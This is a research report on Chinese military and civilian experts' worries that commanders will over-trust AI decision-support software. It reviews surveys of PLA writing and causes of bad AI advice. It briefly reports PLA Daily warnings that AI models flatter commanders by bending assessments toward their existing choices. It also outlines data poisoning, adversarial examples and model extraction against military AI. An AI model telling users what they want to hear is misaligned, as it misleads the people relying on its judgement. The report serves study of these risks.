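# Chinese experts' concerns about over-reliance on AI in military decision-making

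## What is the worry about over-trusting military AI?

Chinese military officers, defence engineers and security scholars have warned for several years that commanders may come to rely too much on artificial intelligence (AI) software that sifts intelligence, estimates what an opponent is about to do and recommends a response. Few of them oppose the software itself, but they worry that officers will believe its output too readily. Most of the experts whose articles Bresnick (2024) surveyed in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* want China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) to have advanced AI, because they see it as the best chance of winning a future war.

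Suppose a staff officer is on duty in a command post during a standoff at sea. Software that combines satellite images, radio intercepts and ship tracks estimates an 87 per cent chance of an enemy missile strike within the hour and recommends striking first. The officer has six minutes to send the assessment up the chain as credible or hold it back. The estimate is based on several thousand pieces of data, and he can read perhaps a dozen of them. His side will lose ships if he holds back a true warning, but it may start the war if he sends on a false one.

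The worry is that military AI may give wrong advice and that people may accept it anyway. Neither problem does much damage alone, since officers who catch a false alarm lose only a few minutes, and officers who trust the software too readily come to no harm when it happens to be right. Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, discusses the combination in his chapter of *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection on AI in China and the United States. He argues that the risk of strategic misjudgement rises greatly if decision-makers depend too heavily on AI for information and advice while the algorithms are biased and the training data is flawed. He adds that deepfakes and cyberattacks can also make the advice unreliable.

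How carefully operators check a system's warnings deserves as much attention as the system's accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system gives 20 false warnings in every 1,000 assessments, and its operators catch 18 of them and act on the other two. If engineers then halve the error rate and the operators are so impressed that they stop checking, they will act on all ten remaining false warnings, five times as many as before.

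The two halves are sometimes linked, because the software can produce the very error that a commander is least likely to catch. In June 2026 writers in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, warned about AI models that bend their answers towards what the user already believes. This "sycophancy" could distort assessments to confirm a choice the commander has already made, Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

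### Advice and weapons

The staff officer is using an AI decision support system, which is software that analyses information and offers a commander assessments, predictions, targets or courses of action, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human approval once a person has switched it on.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on US policy by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how military AI that gives advice but doesn't fire weapons might work. Analysts ask the software to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target starts to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft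 already nearby, and the software suggests a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm. Officers and a military lawyer then weigh the larger risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

Rules on military AI have tended to focus on weapons. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this to an assumption they think is mistaken, that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact. Chinese terminology makes a similar distinction. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines a weapon as a device that directly kills enemy forces, destroys enemy facilities or defends against attack. A program that ranks options does none of this directly, though it would probably fit the broader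 category of "weapons and equipment", which includes technical equipment that supports combat.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows that the line between autonomous weapons and decision support can mean little in practice. In automatic engagement mode, Patriot fires at any threat that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats but an operator must order each engagement, so it works something like a decision-support system connected to a launcher. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified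 track.

A person was in the loop and gave approval. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". The parallel is loose, because Patriot is older than today's AI and its crews had far less time than a commander choosing between war plans. But the case shows that human approval is not a safeguard in itself.

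Better training would not remove the whole problem. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways put it, these systems structure the decision before the human enters it. An analyst who receives a ranked list can reject the top entry but cannot consider a possibility the software left out, and under time pressure can hardly verify what is on the list. A human check is useful when the person has a second source of information and time to consult it, and an officer with six minutes to decide has neither.

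### Too much trust and too little

Over-reliance means depending on a system's output more than its reliability in the situation justifies. For example, an officer may be right to trust software that counts ships in clear weather, but he over-relies on it if he trusts it just as much when the enemy has put out decoys.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. A staff officer who forwards the machine's false warning makes the first kind of error, and a colleague who ignores a lookout's report because the screen shows nothing unusual makes the second. Over-reliance can also arise without any bias,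 for instance if a commander orders his staff to follow the system or leaves them no time to do otherwise.

Most writers on the subject want calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable a system is for the task and conditions. *迈向人机共生时代* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a general psychology paper on joint decisions by people and machines, describes the aim as a balance between over-trust and under-trust. The right level will vary a good deal within a single command post. Chinese defence authors in Bresnick's survey describe current AI as "weak", meaning it suits specific tasks with clear requirements and boundaries but struggles with abstract concepts. On that view, an officer should trust the software's ship count more than its reading of an admiral's intentions.

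Calibration is much harder without explainability, the degree to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output. The 87 per cent might be based on images of crews loading missiles or, equally, on a resemblance to some exercise three years earlier. An officer who cannot tell which can judge the number only by the system's general reputation, and reputation misled the Patriot crews.

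Human control is the requirement that people make, or can stop, decisions to use force. Everyone endorses it, but states differ on what it requires in practice. Qi compares the official US and Chinese positions. The US directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, while China's position is that military AI must be safe, reliable, controllable and always under human control. Neither position specifies how much time a staff officer should have to decide, or what information he should be able to see. American and Chinese experts have held unofficial talks on military AI since 2019. Even in these talks, the two teams wrote parallel glossaries instead of a common one, according to the introduction to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).

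Some Chinese scholars think human control requires more than the ability to stop a system. In *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, a philosophical paper with no particular military focus, Wang and Liu argue that what people call trust in AI is really a functional reliance on expected performance. When users cannot see how the system works and project feelings onto it, that reliance can turn into a false sense of security. Wang and Liu propose "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to human values and moral reasons ("tracking"), and any outcome must be traceable to people who bear responsibility for it ("tracing"). The Patriot operators could have stopped the launch, but that alone probably would not satisfy Wang and Liu.

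Trusting machines too little can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the AEGIS air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and expected an attack, reported a descending military one. Navy training had taught sailors to treat parts of the system as prone to failure. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that a service that favours human judgement over the machine can still fail badly, especially under extreme stress.

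Bresnick found that Chinese authors were deeply concerned that officers would refuse to trust recommendations they could not explain, but also that overreliance could bring automation bias or inadvertent escalation. Both concerns arise because opaque software gives its user no good grounds for either belief or disbelief, so one officer may accept every recommendation and another may ignore them all. Ignoring them would be a serious military loss for a force that had staked its modernisation on AI. Many of these writers are arguing about how to win as much as about restraint, and Bresnick's sources also note that untrustworthy systems may be less effective in war.

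### The PLA and the faster loop

On New Year's Eve 2024, an article in PLA Daily argued that AI should work alongside commanders, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency", in the translation carried by DT Next. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Chinese Communist Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the armed forces and holds authority over nuclear weapons. The CMC has had seven seats since 2017, but only two were still filled in August 2026 after a series of purges, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Because PLA Daily prints nothing without authorisation, Lim stresses that its articles are good evidence of what the institution will publicly endorse, but not of what individual officers think.

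Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation (机械化) gave the force engines, armour, modern ships and aircraft. Informatisation (信息化) uses information technology to improve command, guide precision strikes and exploit space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization (智能化) builds AI into weapons, command and planning. The stages overlap. In a 2017 speech, Xi called for basic mechanisation and progress on informatisation by 2020, and for faster intelligentization. When Bresnick wrote his study, the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and he describes the definitions as purposefully vague.

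*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports an assumption in the PLA debate that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become the norm, with AI and human officers complementing each other in command. If that happens, situations like the staff officer's six minutes will be routine.

Much of the appeal of military AI is speed, which Chinese writers discuss in terms of the OODA loop, a model from American military thought. A fighting force observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, acts, and then starts again. A side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, quotes Chinese engineers who would put AI into every step, as "intelligent sensing, intelligent judgment, intelligent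 decision-making, and intelligent action". In the standoff at sea, the software has already done the observing and most of the orienting, and has proposed a decision, by the time the officer looks at his screen.

AI's speed is part of its military appeal, but it is also a reason to worry about trusting it too much. Some of the time AI saves was wasted on tasks like copying reports from one system to another. But people used some of it to telephone the radar station, argue with each other, or wait for another satellite pass. A force that wants the fastest possible decision loop will be tempted to cut both. Qi warns that, without effective channels for managing a crisis, a fast intelligentized battlefield could slip beyond commanders' control or lead them on (诱导), so that a chance incident quickly grows into a confrontation that is hard to contain. An English text on China-US Focus with near-identical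 wording uses "seduce", which is perhaps closer to the fear that the machine's tempo will draw along a commander who remains in charge.

### Nuclear command

The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, procedures and people that warn nuclear forces and give them orders. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, analysts judge whether a signal is real, leaders choose a response, and protected links carry the order to launch crews. An error near the start of that chain matters more under launch on warning, a posture that allows retaliation before the first warhead lands. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that "human beings and not artificial intelligence" should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted by The Star in *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Yuan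 finds that Chinese analysts who write about NC3 have relatively low trust in AI and emphasize human intervention, but that there is very little public information on how much AI the PLA has put into its own nuclear systems. For Qi, the hardest part is that AI can be used at many points inside a large system of people and machines, so even a leader who gives the order in person may have learned from software that an attack was under way.

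## Who in China voices the worry, and how good is the evidence?

Chinese military academies, arms makers, newspapers and civilian research institutes have all published warnings about military AI. Most of the warnings that foreign researchers have collected are about possible flaws in the technology, such as unexplained answers, poor training data and vulnerability to enemy deception. Far fewer are about officers trusting AI too much. The main foreign surveys together cover several hundred Chinese texts, but they were designed to study other questions, and what they report about over-reliance comes from a handful of authors.

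### The writers

People from the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59 journal articles that Bresnick analysed closely, more than any other group. The most common affiliation, appearing 14 times, is the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main science and engineering university. Military authors can know things about the PLA that outsiders can't. Two writers from the Dalian Naval Academy, for instance, noted in an article on naval gunnery that some military data was still on paper and seldom digitised. But Bresnick points out that even military authors may not know about the latest systems, and that those who do would be unlikely to discuss them in public.

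Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16 of the articles. They probably know better than anyone how sensors and data links fail, but laboratory work is a poor way to learn how a tired officer will respond to a recommendation. Some authors also have commercial interests. In one article that Bresnick cites, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China's sensors were far behind the best foreign ones, then called for an industrial policy to fund companies working on sensor materials and chips. The weakness may well be real, but he had a commercial reason to stress it.

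PLA Daily draws on a wider range of people, including some in operational units. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, reports that the newspaper's articles on AI in 2024 and 2025 came from an air-defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, a heavy combined-arms brigade and a provincial military district, as well as from military universities. An officer in an air-defence brigade is about as close as this literature gets to a staff officer who must decide within minutes. But these articles were about how AI could strengthen the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Wang and colleagues also caution that Chinese news and opinion pieces tend to follow the Party's positions more closely than academic studies do, and may deliberately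 leave out weaknesses.

Academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12 of Bresnick's 59 articles. Another eight articles gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear military links and one came from a ministry. The three civilian institutions that matter most for the security side of the subject are Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Foreign Ministry's China Institute of International Studies, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which publish the journal *Global Review*. Civilian scholars tend to write about crises, law and diplomacy. In 2018, for example, CISS published a report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng on why AI's effect on international security was a cause for worry. They can read the foreign literature and talk to foreign experts, but civilian scholars have no obvious way to watch a PLA command post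 at work.

There may be little PLA use of AI in decision-making to observe yet. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the PLA had used AI to speed up the OODA loop and found only conceptual discussion, with no concrete applications or published results. They did find reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training. A Chinese author's warning that commanders will trust the software too much is therefore most likely a forecast. It may be a good one, but it draws on general knowledge of AI and on the experience of civilians and foreign armed forces, not on a published record of Chinese officers being misled.

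### The surveys

In 2020 CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, published *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study of articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. CSET published Bresnick's study in 2024. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) is an annotated bibliography compiled for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a colonel in Japan's army, reviews a full year of PLA Daily's articles on military theory. The two most recent surveys are the RAND study and Yuan's policy brief, both from 2026.

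| Survey | Texts | Period | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | AI's effect on military capabilities and strategic stability |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them in detail | 2020–2022 | Technical barriers to military AI |
| Su and Yuan | Annotated selection of official documents and articles | To 2023 | AI in nuclear command and decision-making |
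| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily articles, 132 of which mention military AI | 2023 | How the PLA rates AI's potential and limits |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news pieces | January 2024–July 2025 | AI in kill chains and logistics |
| Yuan | No stated corpus | To 2026 | Military AI, especially in nuclear forces |

Bresnick describes his method in the most detail. He searched titles and abstracts in China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals, using pairs of keywords. He discarded irrelevant results and read the remaining 130 articles in full. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to building or fielding military AI, and he logged the concerns and recommendations in each. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals managed by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

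Wang and colleagues started from journals instead of keywords. They found 16 journals by snowballing (following one relevant source to the next) and added all journal publications by faculty at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science. They searched PLA Daily and state television separately. Takagi's design was the simplest and, for some purposes, the best. He took every article on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023, so his results did not depend on a choice of search terms.

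Su and Yuan instead make a claim about Chinese thinking and illustrate it with one or more passages, printed in Chinese and English. This usefully lets readers check the translation, but it doesn't show how many authors hold the view.

### How often over-reliance comes up

Bresnick discusses over-reliance in one sentence, and its endnote cites only *The Development Trend and Security Impact of the Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in *Foreign Affairs Review*. Elsewhere he mentions PLA-affiliated authors who wrote in that journal about a 2011 cyberattack on American drones, and he seems to mean the same article. If so, the clearest statement of the worry in his survey came from military authors writing for a foreign-policy readership.

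The opposite worry, that officers will trust AI too little, is no better documented. Bresnick's note again cites one article, by Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang, on the security of military communication networks. The article may be only an example, so others may have held the same view, but Bresnick's plural ("Chinese observers") isn't enough to show that many did.

There is far more evidence of a general distrust of the technology. Bresnick's table of concerns about trustworthy AI covers explainability, controllability, reliability, robustness, predictability and bias, but has no row for over-reliance. The notes to its 20 entries cite 18 different articles, 13 of them on explainability alone. He offers the entries as examples, so at least 18 of the 59 articles describe some way in which AI does not deserve trust, while he cites one for the danger that people will trust it anyway.

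Even the 18 are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. One of them, a 2020 article by Zeng Zilin about the US Army's efforts to adopt AI, supports a quarter of the table's entries. Zeng may have meant the lessons for China too, but he was not reporting on Chinese equipment.

Bresnick's low count for over-reliance partly reflects the scope of his study. He focused on technology, standards and testing, and says he left out many other concerns in the articles, including those about workforce and operational concepts. A warning that badly trained officers will defer to a machine could easily fall under either of those two headings, so it could appear in the articles he read but not in his report.

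Wang and colleagues address over-reliance more directly. They describe PLA news authors who warned in 2024 about "information cocoons", in which an algorithm keeps showing users the patterns it has identified until they overlook other sources and explanations. A commander in a cocoon could miss vital intelligence because the system never pointed to it, which is the omission form of automation bias. Wang and colleagues also report a worry that AI will make errors so unlike human ones that users won't think to look for them.

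The support for these findings is uneven. Wang and colleagues cite no source for the worry about unfamiliar errors. They say many PLA researchers worry about hallucinations (false output presented as fact), but they cite only one article, which Hu Jianxin published in PLA Daily, not in an academic journal.

Takagi reviewed a year of PLA Daily articles and found 132 that mentioned military AI. Decision-making was the most common of the four main uses they discussed, appearing in 40 articles. The dangers he lists include weapons that escape control, biased training data, unintended first strikes and operations that move faster than political leaders can follow. He does not list commanders trusting the software too readily, and some of the articles even looked forward to a stage at which AI would dominate battlefield decisions. Because Takagi covered every article, the omission is stronger evidence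 that the worry was absent than it would be in a selective survey, but he was summarising 132 texts in a few pages and may have passed over a remark or two.

CSET reported a concern that reliance on AI would leave systems open to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. "Reliance" here means depending on a technology that an enemy can attack. An army could have this problem even if its officers were properly sceptical of everything on their screens.

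Yuan lists four risks in nuclear systems, including reliance on AI analysis that may have been compromised, a problem that lies partly with the people using it. The note to that passage cites two pieces, by Yang Zhirui (2024) and Lu Chuanying (2025). Yuan also says that Chinese analysts have relatively low trust in AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the same note is the only support given, so the statement shouldn't be read as a survey of the field.

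Two texts from 2026, Qi Haotian's chapter and the PLA Daily article on sycophancy, are more direct. Together with Zhang and Du and the "cocoon" text, they show that both civilian and military writers have identified the problem, but not that most Chinese specialists worry about it or that the worry is growing. One way to find out would be to search Chinese journals year by year for 过度依赖 (over-reliance) and 自动化偏见 (automation bias), and read enough of the results to discard the irrelevant ones.

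### What the surveys can miss

Bresnick paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with deterrence, nuclear weapons and strategic stability, and "artificial intelligence" with weapons. None of his search terms concerned commanders, decision support or trust. His search would have missed an article about planning software in a divisional headquarters if its title and abstract contained none of these words.

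Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that emerging technologies could harm strategic stability, whereas Wang and colleagues found little PLA writing on escalation. This difference seems more likely to come from how the surveys selected their sources than from a change in Chinese opinion between 2022 and 2024. Bresnick searched for articles about strategic stability, while Wang and colleagues read journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Armamentarii*, whose authors mostly work on engineering problems. Wang and colleagues also had to rely on abstracts or summaries when journals did not put the full text online. Engineers who warn about careless operators probably do so in a sentence near the end, which an abstract would leave out.

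Age is a bigger problem for Bresnick's survey than for the later ones. The articles he surveyed run to the end of December 2022, one month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The writers were mostly thinking of software that recognises targets, guides missiles or combines sensor data. Takagi reports that by 2023 PLA Daily contributors were proposing that commanders ask a large language model about similar wars in history, and later have it draft whole operational plans. People are probably more likely to over-trust a system that answers in fluent prose than one that draws a box around a ship. Language models also raise a concern about sycophancy that hardly applies to missile seekers.

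More recent writing also deals more directly with decisions. Yuan cites a 2025 article by Zhang Weihua on AI in military decision-making and humanitarian law, and a January 2026 article by Ilaria Carrozza and Bjørnar Sverdrup-Thygeson on the Chinese debate about the ethics of military AI. The RAND study covers this later period only up to July 2025.

Censorship makes it hard to tell whether experts who publish no concerns have none. Bresnick notes that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove entire publications. He also assumes that openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so he treats an author's recommendations as evidence of a weakness. If an engineer writes that China should build better test ranges, Bresnick would infer that the present ones are poor. This is sensible, but it will sometimes mistake a routine closing recommendation for criticism.

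The PLA evidently allows criticism of commanders when the leadership has approved the terms. It openly uses the phrase "five incapables" for things its officers often struggle with, such as judging a situation independently and dealing with the unexpected. So it isn't certain that censors suppress concerns about over-reliance on AI more than concerns about technical faults, even though over-reliance reflects badly on officers as well as equipment.

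Political pressure can also produce warnings. Wang and colleagues recount that when Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of AI in 2025, one of the PLA's official social media accounts accused the company of creating immeasurable risks and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". Statements like this are weak evidence of whether the PLA doubts its own systems. Articles in Chinese specialist journals are better evidence because they are written for other Chinese experts, and Bresnick thinks the writers are unlikely to mislead those readers on purpose.

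The surveys overlap in authorship and sources, so they should not be counted as independent evidence. Yuan wrote the 2026 brief and co-wrote the 2023 bibliography. Yuan and Bresnick cite the same articles on AI and nuclear forces by Wu Xiaolong and co-authors, Han Hongtao and Zhang Dongdong. The brief also shows signs of haste. For example, a footnote to the claim that American military AI would raise the risk of nuclear use reads only "Chinese sources here".

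Chinese authors also borrow arguments from Western work. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose discussion of AI in nuclear forces follows a 2019 article by James Johnson in an English-language journal. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes based on outdated or inaccurate projections. A borrowed argument can still be right, but ten Chinese articles that repeat a Western one are weaker evidence than ten that reach the same view through independent work.

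Wang and colleagues could not determine why PLA authors write so little about escalation and some other dangers. These authors may lack interest, not appreciate the risk, confine the subject to classified or internal journals, or leave it to civilians. Any of these could also explain why so few texts mention over-reliance. If a headquarters in a PLA exercise had accepted one false warning after another, the report would most likely be classified, and the public journals would be no different.

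## Why do Chinese analysts think AI advice can be wrong?

Chinese analysts expect military AI to give bad advice mainly because the PLA has little realistic data to train it on and because an enemy will try to deceive it. Some add that the PLA has no good way to find the errors in peacetime. Most of the detail comes from the 2020 to 2022 articles that Bresnick surveyed. Chinese writing from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on large language models, which avoid some of the older problems but make things up.

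### Data from a peacetime army

To put an 87 per cent chance on a missile strike, software must first learn from past cases what a fleet does in the hours before it attacks. China has few such cases because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Its software could study thousands of voyages in which a foreign fleet left without attacking, but hardly any in which one opened fire. In a 2022 article cited by Bresnick, Li Boxia and three co-authors worry that the PLA lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons.

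Li Boxia's team, and separately Li Longmei and Jia Zhenzhen, argue that a system trained on exercises instead of real combat may behave differently in battle, because exercises lack combat's scale and intensity. For example, if the opposing side in every exercise turns off its radios twenty minutes before attacking because the script requires it, the software will learn that radio silence means an attack, and it will miss an attack by an enemy that keeps using its radios.

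Even a real war might produce poor training data. Many AI systems learn from labelled examples, records with the right answer attached. Li Boxia's team argue that the complexity and confusion of modern combat, along with enemy deception, make it hard to label battle data credibly. If a missile hits a radar contact at night and the contact disappears, an analyst may not know whether it was a missile boat or a decoy, and if he labels it a missile boat, the software will be trained on his guess.

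The PLA also struggles to use the data it has. Qian Guixin and Sheng Da, the Dalian naval authors, say that keeping records on paper causes inaccuracies and stops other parts of the military from training systems on the data. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang write that the PLA keeps poor track of its data and doesn't make it visible to the units and suppliers that might use it. According to Cai Jie and two co-authors, equipment mostly collects and processes information on a single platform and often can't send it to a processing centre in real time. PLA Daily (2023) wrote that uncrewed vehicles had developed separately and did not match the technical standards of crewed platforms of the same type. For example, a frigate's sonar might pick up a faint trace of a submarine while a drone's camera sees a periscope nearby. Together these would be good evidence of a submarine, but software that receives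 only one of them has little evidence.

Bresnick lists data among the problems that may be especially relevant to China, though he did not systematically compare China with the United States. The clearest example is China's lack of combat data, but the American advantage is smaller than it may seem. The United States has fought often since 1979, but never against a navy of China's size, and records of air strikes on insurgents would be of little use in training a model for a fleet battle in the Pacific.

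Foreign analysts also suspect that political pressure distorts the data on which the PLA's AI depends, an argument made in an article summarised by the Royal Australian Air Force. If brigade commanders report every exercise as a success, the software will learn from false reports. Bresnick's survey does not include this among its data problems, but that may only be because Chinese officers could hardly publish such a criticism.

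The Chinese engineers Zeng Zilin and, separately, Chen Qian and Wei Feiming recommend techniques that need fewer examples, such as transfer learning and Bayesian program learning. In transfer learning, engineers might train a model on millions of photographs of merchant ships, then adjust it with a few hundred of warships. Bayesian program learning is meant to infer how something is built from its parts using a handful of examples, much as a person can recognise an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once. Both should help software recognise equipment, but they will probably help much less with predicting an attack, because there is no similar problem with plentiful data to borrow from.

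Other authors propose generating the missing data by simulation. Li Boxia's team warn that this is slow and expensive. A deeper weakness is that a simulated American admiral does what his Chinese programmers think a real one would do, so the software learns their view of the US Navy, including their mistakes. Qian and Sheng suggest working with commercial data firms, which could well fix the paper records but can't supply the missing wartime data.

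### Inside the model

Zeng warns that neural networks trained on too little data perform badly on cases unlike those they learned from. A model trained to spot warships in calm water, for example, may fail in a rough sea. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing worry that bias could cause misjudgements and false alarms. If naval archivists kept detailed records only of foreign destroyer visits that led to incidents, a model trained on that archive would predict an incident for nearly every visit.

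The table below breaks down Bresnick's 20 examples of such concerns, with some of the authors he cites and a hypothetical case from the standoff at sea.

| Concern | Entries | What could happen | Among the authors cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Nobody can find out which data produced the 87 per cent | Zeng; Xue Ying and Fang Chao |
| Predictability | 4 | One ship turns slightly and the estimate falls to 30 per cent | Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang; Leng Xinyu |
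| Reliability | 3 | The software performs well in one patrol and badly in the next | Zhang Dongdong; Sun Haiyong |
| Controllability | 2 | Operators cannot stop the system from passing its warning to other systems | Du Jin; Zhang Guyue |
| Robustness and security | 2 | A decoy with the right shape passes for a missile boat | Zeng; Xue and Fang |
| Bias | 1 | Image software reports the ship type it saw most often in training | Chen, Ge and Song |

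Opacity hides a model's other faults, though an opaque model is not necessarily wrong. If engineers could see that the estimate depended on radio silence, they could ask whether fleets keep radio silence in real operations or only in exercises.

An officer can't learn why a neural network predicts an attack by reading the several million numbers in its calculations. Not every analyst describes AI as mysterious, though. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, call current AI a tool that processes data according to explicit rules, and they expect it to speed up the decision loop without upsetting nuclear stability. They are right about the rules in a narrow sense, because a neural network's calculations are exact and an engineer can print out every number.

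All armed forces face faults of this kind, and Bresnick finds that the Chinese concerns largely match the Pentagon's. *Trust But Verify*, a US Air University paper that compares language models for military decision support, also finds that no model is perfect, though it rates some as more suitable than others.

### An enemy who studies the software

Unlike a civilian weather model, a military AI system faces adversaries who may try to fool it. Chen, Ge and Song warn that an adversary could contaminate a system's training data. Yuan, drawing on Zhang Gaosheng and others, describes the aim as making the system misclassify its inputs. For example, an enemy might post thousands of pictures online of missile launchers labeled as crane trucks, hoping that Chinese engineers will collect them as training data.

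The enemy can also change what the sensors see without touching the training data. Zeng notes that deep neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a pattern painted on a deck might lead software to mistake a destroyer for a container ship. Chen Weijun and two co-authors also worry about more traditional tricks, such as camouflage and false targets for electro-optical sensors.

An enemy can also mislead a model without using false pictures. Richter, in an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, cites a PLA Daily piece from July 2021 on adversaries who deliberately reveal or hide information according to how a model weighs it. If the enemy learns that the software treats radio silence as the best sign of an attack, it can keep using its radios as normal until it has launched its missiles. Richter calls this data poisoning, but it would work just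 as well on a model whose training data was perfect, and all the information the model received could be true.

Deepfakes can lead to wrong advice even if the model analyses its input correctly. Richter reports that Chinese experts have considered the possibility of someone leaking fake video or audio of senior leaders to another country's intelligence services.

Most of these tricks require the enemy to know the software well, but he may be able to learn how it behaves without stealing it. In January 2026, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a paper on extracting a model's abilities without access to its internal parameters, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* (2026). They proposed defences that hide the logical information a model's outputs can reveal. An enemy with a good copy of the model could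 test deceptions on it until one worked.

Chinese authors recommend several protections. Wang and Hu favour a "zero-trust" network, which checks every user and device at every request, including those already inside it. Gao Zilong and colleagues suggest blockchain, a shared record that makes later tampering easy to detect. These measures could protect stored data and the links between systems, but they don't address deception of a sensor that is working properly, such as by a decoy.

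Collecting more data to remedy its scarcity also makes deception easier. Bresnick cites Du Jin, and separately Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors, for the point that more data is harder to protect and gives an adversary more chances to alter it. If the PLA digitised its archives and shared them across every service, it would train better models, but an intruder would have more data to corrupt.

### Testing for a war that has not happened

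Zeng considers test and evaluation essential for establishing what intelligent systems can do, as do Xue Ying and Fang Chao. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario. The same is true of software that gives advice. Suppose its estimate depends on only ten conditions, such as weather, jamming and the number of civilian ships, and each can take five values. Testing all of the roughly 9.8 million combinations at one minute each would take more than 18 years, and an enemy could still introduce a condition that the tests didn't cover.

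Niu and Wang add that tests can themselves cause safety problems, and other authors complain about the cost. Xue and Fang find it hard to measure how intelligent a system is. These difficulties affect any military, but Chinese authors are more inclined to treat the lack of standards as China's own problem. Xu Chenhua says the standardisation of intelligent weapons is still at an early stage. Without common standards, one supplier can report 95 per cent accuracy on clear photographs and another 95 per cent on photographs full of decoys, and a buyer may think the two products are equally good.

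Xu wants standards for algorithms, data and testing, while Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou want standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles. Both proposals would make suppliers' claims easier to compare. But suppliers can tune their products to a fixed dataset, so the PLA would need to keep some of the data secret and replace it regularly.

Components that work well on their own can still form a bad system when combined. Wang and Hu therefore want everyone involved, including device makers, network suppliers and users, to test their products rigorously before linking them. Bresnick explains that the combined system should then be tested too, giving the example of a drone that must pass first alone and then as part of a swarm. A radar that is right 99 per cent of the time may pass its own trial, but planning software that treats each of its contacts as certain may still give bad advice.

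Testing cannot cover every situation, but it could give officers a list of the conditions in which a system has worked or failed, which would be far more useful than a single accuracy score.

### Language models in command work

Large language models weaken some of these complaints. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, so a shortage of labelled examples matters less. They can discuss deterrence or an admiral's motives, whereas the experts Bresnick cites said that AI struggled with abstract concepts. They can also combine reports written in different formats. *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* (2026), a Chinese engineering paper, proposes a language model specialised for command and control that would work with other models to help commanders make decisions from fragmented data. The proposal is meant to address the limited help that the existing shared data platform gives with decisions, so scattered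 data was evidently still a concern.

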